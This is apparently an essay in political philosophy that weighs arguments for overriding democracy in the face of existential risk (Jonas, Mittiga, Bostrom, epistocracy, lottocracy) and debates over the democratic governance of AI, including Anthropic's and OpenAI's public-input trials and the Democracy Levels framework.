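The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early argument for the advantages of autocracy in an ecological emergency. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had given people the power to end human life on earth, and with it a duty to make sure genuine human life continues. When forecasts conflict, he thought, people should give more weight to the bad ones, a rule he called the heuristics of fear. He expected the duty to require severe sacrifices. An autocrat could impose them without first getting the consent of the people making them, while elected politicians have to attend to present interests.

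Jonas described the advantages of a well-informed and well-meaning autocrat, but he had no reliable method for finding one. He did not recommend the communist governments of his time, and he spent much of the book attacking Marxist hopes of utopia. *Hans Jonas’ Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) nevertheless reads him as favouring a government that controls every aspect of life, and warns that such a government could dehumanise the people it was protecting. That would be a failure by Jonas's own standard, since he wanted to preserve genuine human life and not just the species. More sympathetic readers think he raised the prospect of tyranny to frighten people into changing voluntarily while they still could.

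Mittiga gives a more developed argument, based on two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy is a government's ability to keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy is the use of power in ways that citizens can accept. The standards for acceptable use have varied greatly over time, and today they usually include democracy and individual rights. Normally a government can meet both demands. When it can't, Mittiga thinks safety comes first, because nobody can enjoy democracy or rights in a society that has collapsed.

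Mittiga argues that people already accept this in practice. Abraham Lincoln suspended important constitutional rights during the American Civil War, and democracies restricted movement and delayed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic, often without losing their basic legitimacy. If democratic procedures prevented an adequate response to climate change, he says, governments could legitimately restrict meat-eating, censor climate denial or bar people with close ties to polluting industries from office. They could also create bodies with the power to overturn referendums against carbon taxes. This is very close to what the officials want to do about the laboratories.

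Mittiga calls his argument a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarianism. He argues that societies that don't want to make authoritarian power legitimate should prevent the emergencies that would require it. He also suggests that emergency measures should be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed, and that the government must not be the source of the danger. He thinks Chile's government was the source when it declared martial law against protesters in 2019. He denies that good climate policy alone could make a fully authoritarian government such as China's legitimate, so long as liberal democracy can survive in at least some areas of political life.

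By these standards, the officials probably shouldn't use the statute yet. The danger is spread over ten years, so they have time to publish their evidence, offer the patients something in return and ask for another vote. But on the advisers' figures, each year of delay lowers the chance of saving everybody by 1 in 20,000, an expected loss of about 400,000 lives. Officials who took that number seriously might well decide that the override was already necessary.

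Being alive is a condition of having any rights, but it doesn't follow that every improvement in safety matters more than every right. People accept small risks of death for things much less important than democracy. Mittiga can reply that he means only serious and credible threats. But he also says that a state vulnerable enough to future threats already lacks foundational legitimacy, and by that standard every government since the invention of the hydrogen bomb may have lacked it. If the emergency never ends, his limits do little to keep the suspension temporary.

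ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* accepts much of Mittiga's terminology but rejects his diagnosis. It argues that Western states have failed on climate change because they aren't really democratic, and that they need a radical renewal of democracy. If lobbyists are blocking policies that most citizens would support, taking power away from citizens would be the wrong remedy. But Mittiga also cites cases in which the voters themselves rejected climate policies, such as a carbon tax in Washington State, and greater equality might not have changed their minds.

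### Permanent dangers and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Emergency rule can be temporary only if the danger passes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if it didn't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very difficult to produce, but nobody knew in 1933 that this would be the case. If they could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed and governments might have executed people for owning glass.

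The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No institution can reliably stop states from acting in ways that endanger everyone.
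- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Such an event need not be an existential catastrophe.

Persuading people not to be destructive would help less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one such person to devastate civilisation or many thousands. Halving their number moves it down 0.3 steps on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. If the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of three to six steps, halving changes the outcome in only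 about 5% to 10% of cases.

Bostrom therefore concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In one of his examples, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene when it finds any. Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so governments might have to build it before they knew whether they needed it. Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

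He doesn't endorse building the system. He calls the hypothesis an open question and says it provides a reason, which other reasons may outweigh, for stronger policing and global governance. In the meantime he suggests smaller measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and emphasises the dangers of relying too much on governance.

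This argument doesn't require any country to give up elections. Bostrom wants the policing to prevent acts that nearly everybody condemns, and voters who had just seen several cities destroyed would probably demand it. His argument gives little support to the officials with the emergency statute, because most voters want the laboratories to stay open. The conflict with democracy would arise between countries. If one country's voters refused the surveillance, an effective global institution might have to impose it. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could also do this, and most of the people it controlled would have no vote in its elections.

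### Replacing democracy

Porter and Gibbons mention epistocracy and lottocracy as systems that might reduce existential risk better than democracy in some circumstances. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan describes several kinds of epistocracy. A state could require voters to pass an exam, give extra votes to people who know more, or let a council of well-informed citizens veto laws. It could also let everyone vote and take a short test of political knowledge, then use statistics to estimate how the population would have voted if fully informed.

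The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends lottocracy in *Against Elections* (2014). He would replace the elected legislature with many smaller ones, each dealing with a single subject such as agriculture or health. The 300 members of each legislature would be chosen by lot for three years and would hear from experts before making laws. Guerrero is particularly worried that powerful interests can capture elected politicians, who need money and support for their campaigns.

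The two systems address different faults. An epistocracy might reduce the influence of ignorant voters, but it would keep elections, and a well-informed voter can still prefer low taxes to the safety of people who don't yet exist. A lottocracy would remove the pressure to win the next election, but its members would start out no better informed than anyone else, and they would leave office after three years without having to answer for their decisions. A country could combine the two by choosing legislators at random from people who had passed a test, but the test would have to be fair, and Arneson thinks nobody knows how to write a fair one.

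Somebody would also have to introduce the new system. A majority could vote for a twenty-year trial of lottocracy with an automatic referendum at the end, and even many committed democrats could accept that experiment. But people who had just voted to keep the laboratories open would have little reason to approve a system designed to overrule them. Supporters might then have to impose it on the electorate whose judgment they distrusted. Porter and Gibbons leave open how much a society should experiment and how it should judge the results, so their argument does not settle whether supporters may impose the system.

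## The case for democratic control of AI, and its critics

In the invented case, officials want to overrule voters who have accepted a danger. Advanced AI often presents the opposite problem, because a company decides how much danger everyone else faces without asking voters. Anyone who thinks the officials would wrong the voters by closing the laboratories seems to have at least as strong a reason to object to the company. People who care only about results will want to know whether voters would decide better than the company's staff.

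People use the phrase "democratising AI" for several aims. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over how society governs it. These aims can conflict. If companies restricted access to a dangerous model because the public wanted them to, fewer people could build things with it. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* adds that access is only a small part of democracy, which is mainly about making collective decisions fairly. The arguments below concern who governs AI.

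### Risks that nobody voted for

Suppose a company is about to release a powerful new model, and its own engineers think the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity. The owners expect to make $100 billion. If everyone dies, they lose a company worth $500 billion, so their expected financial loss is only half a billion dollars. Even owners who want to live may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying for a fortune. Everyone else runs the same risk for a much smaller reward, and the expected loss is eight million lives.

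An instrumentalist can object that a company's owners will gamble too much if they collect most of the gains and bear few of the losses. She might want voters involved because they would count the losses that the owners ignore. Others think there is something wrong with even a good gamble if the company had no right to stake everyone's lives on it. The blogger Andy Masley criticises much of what people say about democratic AI, but in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* he shares this worry about existential risks that citizens never agreed to. He compares it with people's claim to control whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons.

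Having a say is much weaker than giving consent. If the company needed everyone's consent, a single person could block almost any technology. A vote avoids this problem, but it lets 51% of voters expose the other 49% to a danger they rejected. A national vote would also exclude most of the people at risk, as with the referendum on the laboratories.

Companies also sell cars and medicines without holding a referendum on each one. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) think the moral case for making a decision democratically is stronger when the decision harms third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Decisions that risk extinction clearly meet all three conditions, while decisions about a chatbot's sense of humour probably meet none. So the argument supports democratic control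 over a few very important decisions but gives little reason to extend it to the rest.

Democratic control also doesn't guarantee a safer decision. The voters in the referendum on the laboratories accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk, and an electorate that wanted new medicines might let the company release its model too. Someone who wants democratic control only to slow AI down is predicting that voters would choose to slow it, and would have to drop the demand if that prediction were wrong.

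### The people who study and build the technology

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that a small and unusual group has shaped the study of existential risk. They are writing about researchers, not AI companies, but they note that the researchers' ideas resemble those popular in Silicon Valley and that several of the field's main funders made their money in technology.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant way of thinking the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism aims for as much well-being as possible, including that of people who might never exist, and transhumanism is the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human. They think very few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the much broader family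 that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

Cremer and Kemp argue that these unusual beliefs affect what looks like neutral analysis of risk, though they accept that unusual beliefs can be true. For example, one of Bostrom's definitions counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would then be in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Someone who accepts this definition can't treat a permanent halt to advanced technology as a way of avoiding existential catastrophe, because the halt would itself be one.

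Cremer and Kemp find a similar pattern in Ord's recommendations. He considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but he recommends research on making very capable AI safe instead of delaying it or putting it under democratic control. They observe that researchers in the same field are often more willing to stop dangerous research in biology. One explanation is that biology is easier to control. Another, which Cremer and Kemp suspect, is that AI is central to the future these researchers hope for. They offer no direct evidence about anyone's motives, but their suspicion is a good reason to consult people with other hopes for the future.

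One could object that these people are scholars and don't make the decisions, but Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars are deliberately gaining influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General has referred to existential risk, and a British think tank has passed on researchers' recommendations to the government. Porter and Gibbons's point that voters can't choose a policy that isn't on the ballot strengthens this answer. If a narrow group decides which options ministers hear about, elections may do little to correct its blind spots.

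Cremer and Kemp want researchers to put policies for reducing risk to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval. They argue that diverse groups judge better, but they rely on Hong and Page's theorem, so objections to the theorem also apply to their argument. They also argue that ordinary citizens would veto monstrous plans, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a minuscule improvement in the odds of settling other galaxies. This seems right, and an instrumentalist could accept it. Finally, they argue that the future of the species is a shared project, so those who study it shouldn't ignore what its members want. This reason would hold even if assemblies judged no better than experts.

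The criticism also affects people who warn about AI, because voters who distrust existential-risk researchers as unrepresentative may dismiss a sound warning along with the utopian hopes. Cremer and Kemp try to prevent this by separating the study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of which futures would be good. A biologist and a priest could then agree about the danger from a pathogen even if they disagree about space settlement. The separation is only partial because, as they admit, risk analysis always involves some value judgments. They think it fails badly for the long reflection, which is supposed to begin once humanity is safe, because people couldn't know whether humanity was safe without already agreeing on which futures were worth protecting.

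### Imposed values and private power

An AI company also has to decide what its systems will and won't do for people. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two common answers, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several parties. If a landlord asks an assistant to write a frightening letter to a tenant, the landlord's intention is clear, but the assistant's designers still need to work out what the tenant is owed.

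Gabriel and Keeling also think these answers have the wrong kind of justification. Even if a company's moral views were excellent, building them into systems that millions of people depend on could amount to "unjust value imposition or even domination". They think the principles should instead come from a fair process. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. This is close to the view of democracy as a fair compromise, with the company as a powerful party that could easily settle everything its own way.

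In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that advanced AI could concentrate power enough to threaten democracy, and he proposed an international network of nonprofit laboratories. Kolodny's theory helps explain why such concentration would be objectionable even if the AI's owners had good values and never tried to seize power. If the owners of a few AI systems could determine how other people work, learn and argue, they would rank above everyone else.

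A company could reduce this inequality by giving its model away. But the political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl, in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), worry about both concentrated power and the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them. Publishing a model that could help somebody make a plague would equalise power but endanger everyone. Public control over a restricted system might avoid both dangers, but only if the public really controlled it.

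Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, rely on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of domination, in which people live under domination if others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no control in return. The ranking algorithms that decide what billions of people read seem to fit this description. So do some government algorithms, such as those that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have adopted without a political decision. Public ownership of AI therefore isn't enough to prevent domination, since officials can also dominate people.

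### The justificatory gap

Steingrüber and Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes instrumental from non-instrumental justifications, which helps to sort these arguments. The argument about unrepresentative researchers is mainly instrumental, because the concern is that their judgments will be distorted, while the argument about value imposition is mainly non-instrumental. The arguments about risk and private power have both forms.

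Steingrüber and Baum doubt the instrumental arguments. Affected people may know their own interests better than moral philosophers do, but they sometimes seem to vote against those interests. Defenders of democracy have to show that experts would do worse. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't settle this, partly because a panel of experts could also take a majority vote. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer, and many people want a democratic procedure for choosing an AI's values because they aren't sure there is one.

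The main non-instrumental argument begins with this uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about morality, about whether moral questions have objective answers, and about how anyone could discover them. A company therefore can't justify its AI's behaviour to users by proving that the AI follows the correct moral rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this missing justification the "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic control hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say in making the rules. They think people can then have reason to accept rules that nobody can prove correct.

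Suppose a personal assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum think the problem is more likely to be coercion than authority, because the assistant doesn't order anyone to become a vegetarian and merely stops its user from doing something. For this to justify democratic control, four things would have to be true:

1. The designers can coerce people through the assistant's rules.
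2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts choosing the rules without such a procedure could not avoid or justify the coercion.

The first claim depends on whether the owner has alternatives. If the owner can easily use another assistant or walk to a butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. It becomes coercive if nearly every shop accepts orders only from that assistant. Experts could therefore avoid much of the problem without a vote by ensuring that several assistants with different values are available.

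But letting people choose among competing models does nothing about a risk of extinction, since nobody can escape extinction by switching products. It may even increase the risk, because only one of a hundred models would have to help somebody build a biological weapon. Choice works best for disagreements about ordinary behaviour, where the case for democratic control was already weakest.

The second claim raises a difficulty, because people who say that everyone is uncertain about morality must also be fairly confident that coercion is usually wrong. These positions are compatible, since someone can be much surer about the ethics of coercion than of eating meat, but Steingrüber and Baum think supporters of democratic control should explain this difference in confidence.

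Experts might also have a way to choose rules despite their uncertainty, such as "maximising expected choiceworthiness", which means scoring each option according to several moral views and weighting the scores by how likely each view is to be right. Suppose the designers are 70% confident that buying meat is fine and 30% confident that it is seriously wrong. They score ordering it as 1 if it is fine and −5 if it is wrong, and refusing as 0. The expected score for ordering is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the assistant refuses.

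A hungry user is unlikely to feel less imposed upon because the designers used a calculation. He could reasonably ask who chose −5, since at −2 the assistant would have placed the order. Cremer and Kemp mention doubts about whether moral views can be compared on one scale, and say that this kind of method tends to favour total utilitarianism once it includes enormous future populations. If so, a supposedly neutral rule could lead back to the unrepresentative outlook they wanted to avoid.

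The third claim may be the hardest to defend. A democratic procedure needs its own rules, such as giving every vote equal weight, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that some people affected could reasonably reject those rules. Waldron's argument for majority voting faces a similar regress. They also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. Nearly everyone would forbid an assistant to help with murder, but that agreement doesn't settle what it should say about abortion or blasphemy. If the designers add more rules to cover these subjects, they are imposing values again.

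Democratic procedures can settle a question without agreement, contrary to what this second worry assumes. A majority could decide by vote what the assistant says about blasphemy, and the outvoted users would live under a rule they reject. Whether the vote would make that rule legitimate depends on whether Christiano or Waldron is right that an equal say gives people reason to respect a decision they consider mistaken. Someone who rejects those arguments for governments has no obvious reason to accept them for AI.

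Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone. They suggest, for example, that the public could identify the considerations relevant to a decision and experts could add any the public had missed. They also want safeguards against AI monopolies and against AI systems whose values are too similar. These proposals are sensible, but they leave open who should prevail if the experts and the public still disagree.

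### Himmelreich's objections to more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

- AI doesn't create a demand for legitimacy that participation would satisfy.
- Participation duplicates what existing institutions do.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
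- It is morally short-sighted and creates new problems.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that people complain about.

The first objection depends partly on whether AI or the institution using it does the governing. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain, Himmelreich thinks an institution may need democratic approval if it has pervasive effects on people's lives, but that AI always works as part of some institution and has no pervasive effects of its own. On this view, if a police force uses a biased program, people should demand legitimacy from the police force. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks couldn't exist without their algorithms, so nobody can neatly separate the institution from the technology.

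They also reject the claim that existing institutions make participation redundant. Citizens of the European Union elect the people who make its AI laws, but those laws leave many important choices to companies. A law requiring AI systems to watermark their output, for example, wouldn't mean that voters had decided to let employers replace translators with AI. The reply is correct, but it may apply too broadly, because no law settles everything. If every remaining choice that affected people needed another vote, citizens would have little time for anything else. Parliament can also decide to leave a choice to employers because it thinks they should make it.

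A more serious problem is that participation takes time and effort that some people can't easily spare. The people an unemployment agency's algorithm treats worst may be too ill or busy to attend meetings about it, so wealthier participants might speak for them and misjudge their needs. Payment would help some people attend. Wielinga and Buijsman also recommend asking affected people to oversee AI more than to design it, because unpaid design advice mostly benefits the owner. If effective participation is impossible, they think decision-makers should find other ways to learn what people need.

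On the last objection, Himmelreich argues that a democratic vote won't necessarily stop a hiring program from discriminating, and that a prejudiced majority might even want it to discriminate. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that participation can help if it really represents groups who are usually ignored, but their main reply is that it matters whether or not it helps. They cite research by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) on an algorithm for dividing goods. Explaining the algorithm didn't improve people's opinion of its fairness, but letting groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

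This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may have just discovered that the original division was best. And even if being heard makes people feel better about a decision, a company could make them feel heard without giving up any power, whereas the moral argument depends on people having real influence.

Himmelreich wants AI to remain under democratic control, and he wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out collective decisions. An elected parliament could satisfy him by giving a competent regulator the power to refuse a dangerous model, without holding any citizens' workshops. This could also satisfy someone worried about imposed risks, who needs the public to control the decision but not necessarily to attend meetings about it.

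In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have disadvantages and claim only that people have dismissed it too quickly. One can accept this modest defence and still think that Himmelreich is right about many particular proposals.

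### Masley on unpopular technologies

Masley is more concerned about majorities. He distinguishes "pluralist" democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs share power without imposing a way of life on each other, from "homogenizing" democracy, which tries to find the good values of the real people and make everyone live by them. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. If the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, they will probably lose the vote, and most people would think it had violated the Muslims' freedom.

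Masley thinks some opponents of data centres make a similar mistake when they say that nobody wants these buildings. Many people use AI, and about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. A critic may think these users are wrong, but treating them as if they don't exist excludes them from the debate. In his view, a product's existence isn't undemocratic just because most people dislike it.

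On the minimal definition, however, a town that banned data centres after a fair vote would have acted democratically. Masley's real objection is that the majority would have used its power too broadly, which is an argument for individual rights and limits on government. Many people would accept that argument against banning a mosque but not against banning a data centre. Democracies already ban some drugs and fireworks that a minority enjoys. So a defender of the ban could agree that the users deserve a hearing and still think it acceptable for the majority to outvote them.

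Masley has a stronger point about the models' values. Developers who hope the public will make AI fairer may assume that the public agrees with them. He thinks current models are more liberal than most people. A model with the average American's opinions would, he thinks, give uncertain answers about evolution and be much more conservative in general, and he is glad that current models are different. He would rather let communities with different beliefs have their own models, and he feels no obligation to consult the Taliban about a private company's chatbot.

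This is consistent for someone who thinks chatbots are ordinary private products. Masley accepts that the case would be different if AI came to determine almost everything that happened on Earth, because then even the Taliban's opinions would be relevant. He also accepts that citizens may demand unusual interventions against existential risk and extreme concentrations of power. Ovadya and colleagues, on the other side, agree that people should generally make their own choices about AI, unless those choices seriously affect others or users can't easily switch to another system. The two sides disagree mostly about which AI decisions already fall under these exceptions.

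### Public input in practice

Companies have sometimes tried to share decisions with outsiders. In an interview that Masley quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes an ethics board at Google, DeepMind's owner, with nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. One member, the head of a conservative think tank, had made offensive remarks about gay and transgender people. Critics campaigned against her appointment, other members resigned, and by Suleyman's account two years of preparation collapsed within a week. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, concluded that representative oversight means giving power to people whose opinions a company's staff may find repugnant.

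Later trials asked larger groups for their opinions, using methods that can serve either experts or the public. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that today's main techniques for giving AI systems values can't make controversial answers politically legitimate. One such technique is constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a list of written principles. Steingrüber and Baum answer that these techniques only put values into a system, and that a company still has to choose the values. Either philosophers or citizens could write the list.

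The AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried the second approach in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 American adults proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or roughly 35 each, so a typical participant judged only about 3% of the statements. Anthropic removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support across groups with different opinions, and turned them into principles for training.

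About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it did about as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on one standard test. The trial therefore showed that a company could use the public's principles without making its model noticeably worse. But the list kept only broadly supported statements, so it avoided the disagreements that people most need a fair procedure to settle. This fits Steingrüber and Baum's worry about minimal agreement. The participants were also all American, although a deployed model has users in other countries.

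Little changed afterwards in the models that people used. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles and used one of them in training a deployed model. Anthropic had not promised to do more.

In 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, instead paid other people to invent procedures. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied to its *Democratic inputs to AI* programme, and ten received $100,000 each. Some built tools for online deliberation, while others worked on ways of representing different opinions fairly. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions. In early 2024 it announced a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave. It changed some of its written rules in response, but not others.

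*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises the quality of such consultations as well as their lack of power. Citing participants' comments, it argues that they hadn't understood the purpose of the task or the basic limitations of language models, and it blames the organisers for failing to prepare them. Organisers could fix this, but doing so takes time and money, which strengthens Himmelreich's point about resources. A company also has a fairly good excuse for ignoring answers to a technical question from people who had only a few minutes to spare for it.

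AI itself might make deliberation easier by summarising opinions or finding common ground. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this use but says the evidence shows only that parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably in general. It recommends using AI to support public discussion and leaving the decisions to people. A company would have an obvious conflict of interest if its model summarised citizens' views on whether to restrict that company.

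### Input and control

A company can consult people at length and then do what it had already planned. If citizens make 100 recommendations and the company adopts the 60 that it agreed with anyway, it can truthfully announce that it accepted most of the public's advice, although the public changed nothing. To make such differences visible, Ovadya and colleagues created the Democracy Levels framework, which measures how much power over a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a new AI model, the levels might look like this:

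| Level | Who has the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | Executives choose the release date |
| L1 | The public informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, which executives interpret as they like |
| L2 | The public specifies a default decision | The panel's release rules apply unless the company vetoes them under a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | The public makes a binding decision | The company must follow the panel's rules if they are feasible and within its remit |
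| L4 | Binding decisions start automatically | A panel must meet whenever a new model passes a danger threshold |
| L5 | The public also governs the procedure | Democratic bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's trial at L1, along with Meta's public forums on AI. The trial could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them. The framework therefore supports the critics who say that giving input isn't the same as having control. Companies that claim to be democratic can also use it to make specific commitments.

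A higher level isn't always better, because a binding decision by badly informed participants may be worse than good advice. The framework therefore also assesses whether a process is representative and deliberative, whether the company can commit itself, and whether the public trusts the result. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, shows why this second assessment is necessary. Its power over those cases is at L4 because its decisions are regular and binding, but Meta didn't design it to be democratically representative.

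Ovadya and colleagues mostly have in mind panels of citizens chosen by lot. They call a process democratic if it involves "a kind of equality" among participants at an essential stage. This standard is looser than equal suffrage, so a company that reached L5 with such panels would have moved more towards lottocracy than towards democracy in the minimal sense. That difference matters a great deal to someone who thinks each person is owed an equal say, though it may not matter to someone who values lotteries because they produce thoughtful decisions.

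An elected legislature can give everyone that equal say, at least within one country, by making laws about when companies may release a model, when they must stop training one and who may inspect it. Ovadya and colleagues think companies should experiment with democratic procedures as well, because they know their systems better than regulators do and can act faster. They also argue that doing so could cost a company less than reacting to regulation or losing the public's trust. This argument may persuade executives, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because a company might set up an impressive panel mainly to convince legislators that they don't need to act.

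The company also might not keep its promise once doing so became expensive. Suppose a panel at L3 delays a release for six months, and a rival with no panel releases an equally dangerous model after two. The first company has lost money, and the public is in almost the same danger as before. Its investors would probably press it to abandon the panel, and it could do so unless the commitment were legally enforceable. Ovadya and colleagues hope that better procedures can be fast, and that democratic commitments might even ease the race between companies by showing rivals that a company has good intentions. But the people exposed to the risk need some control over every company able to create it, including companies in countries where they can't vote.

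## Can the size of the stakes override equal political say?

If people deserve some control over risks others impose on them, most of the people who deserve it may not exist yet. A company that releases a dangerous model puts at risk everyone who might live over the next million years, and so do voters who keep a dangerous laboratory open. There might be so many of these people that a very small improvement in humanity's chances of survival would matter more than the result of any vote.

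### The argument from scale

Let *V* again stand for the worth of abiding by a vote, leaving its effects aside. Let *F* stand for the worth of humanity's long-run future, and *d* for the amount by which bypassing the vote would lower the probability of extinction. The expected gain from bypassing the vote is then *d* × *F*, so officials should bypass it whenever

*d* × *F* > *V*.

If the future is worth a million times as much as abiding by the vote, then on this argument overriding the vote is justified whenever it cuts the risk of losing that future by more than one in a million. Closing the laboratories would cut the risk by one in 2,000, which is 500 times that threshold.

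A democrat could set a higher value on the vote, but a larger estimate of the future population can always offset it. The estimate of a hundred trillion future people assumes that humanity stays on Earth. Schmidt and Barrett report that Greaves and MacAskill's estimates run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ people if humanity might settle other planets or create digital minds. Even the lowest is 10,000 times the Earth-only estimate, which would cut the required reduction from one in a million to one in ten billion.

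The inequality assumes that officials can measure the value of an equal say and of humanity's survival on a common scale. It also assumes that value adds up, so that twice as many good lives are worth twice as much. Some philosophers think creating happy people is neither good nor bad, and on their view *F* includes little more than the interests of people now alive.

Treating *V* as a fixed sum is reasonable for a single referendum but not for abolishing democracy. Suppose an equal say makes every generation's life 1% better. Permanently abolishing democracy would then reduce the future's value by 1%, however large the future is. If humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving as a democracy, abolition would have to raise that chance by about 0.84 percentage points to make up for that loss, which is over 8,000 times more than one in a million. The argument from scale is therefore much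 stronger for one-off overrides than for abolishing democracy.

Finally, officials need reliable probabilities. If their estimate of *d* could be off by one in ten thousand in either direction, a calculated gain of one in a million is almost no evidence that the override would help, because it might just as easily raise the risk. They must also subtract any chance that bypassing the vote leads to permanent tyranny.

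### Equal say as a constraint

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, and raising the number to six doesn't change their minds. Someone who sees an equal political say as a right like the patient's right not to be killed will refuse to weigh it against the size of the stakes.

Greaves and MacAskill leave room for this reply. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends them in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, points out that their principle about high stakes applies only where "there are no serious side-constraints", meaning limits on what people may do for the sake of good results. If an equal say is a serious limit of this kind, their principle doesn't support overriding a vote. Justifying an override would require the stronger claim that high enough stakes outweigh even serious constraints.

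Many people who believe in constraints accept the stronger claim because the alternative is very hard to defend. If the constraint were absolute, officials would have to respect the referendum even if closing the laboratories were certain to save everyone, including those who voted against it. *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (Halstead 2016) finds that nearly all democratic theorists, including Christiano and Rawls, would allow undemocratic procedures when nothing else could prevent a severe injustice. Zsolt Kapelner, who defends democracy's non-instrumental value in his dissertation, also concedes that emergencies can outweigh it.

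This exception may be much wider than these theorists intended. Halstead argues that rich democracies commit severe injustices in most areas of policy, including long prison sentences for minor drug offences, factory farming and immigration controls. He lists the failure to deal with existential risks as another obvious candidate. Halstead doesn't defend the principle himself or claim that a better undemocratic procedure is available. But if he is right about the injustices, people who accept the principle can't reserve the exception for rare emergencies. Their support for democracy should then depend largely on whether anything else would work better.

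The exception is also hard to apply to risks. Halstead's principle concerns injustices that a procedure would actually produce, and the referendum probably won't produce a catastrophe. Officials who may act only when a catastrophe is otherwise certain will usually act too late. If they may act on a probability, they have to decide how large it must be, and multiplying it by the number of lives at stake gives something like *d* × *F* again.

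### Priority over other goods

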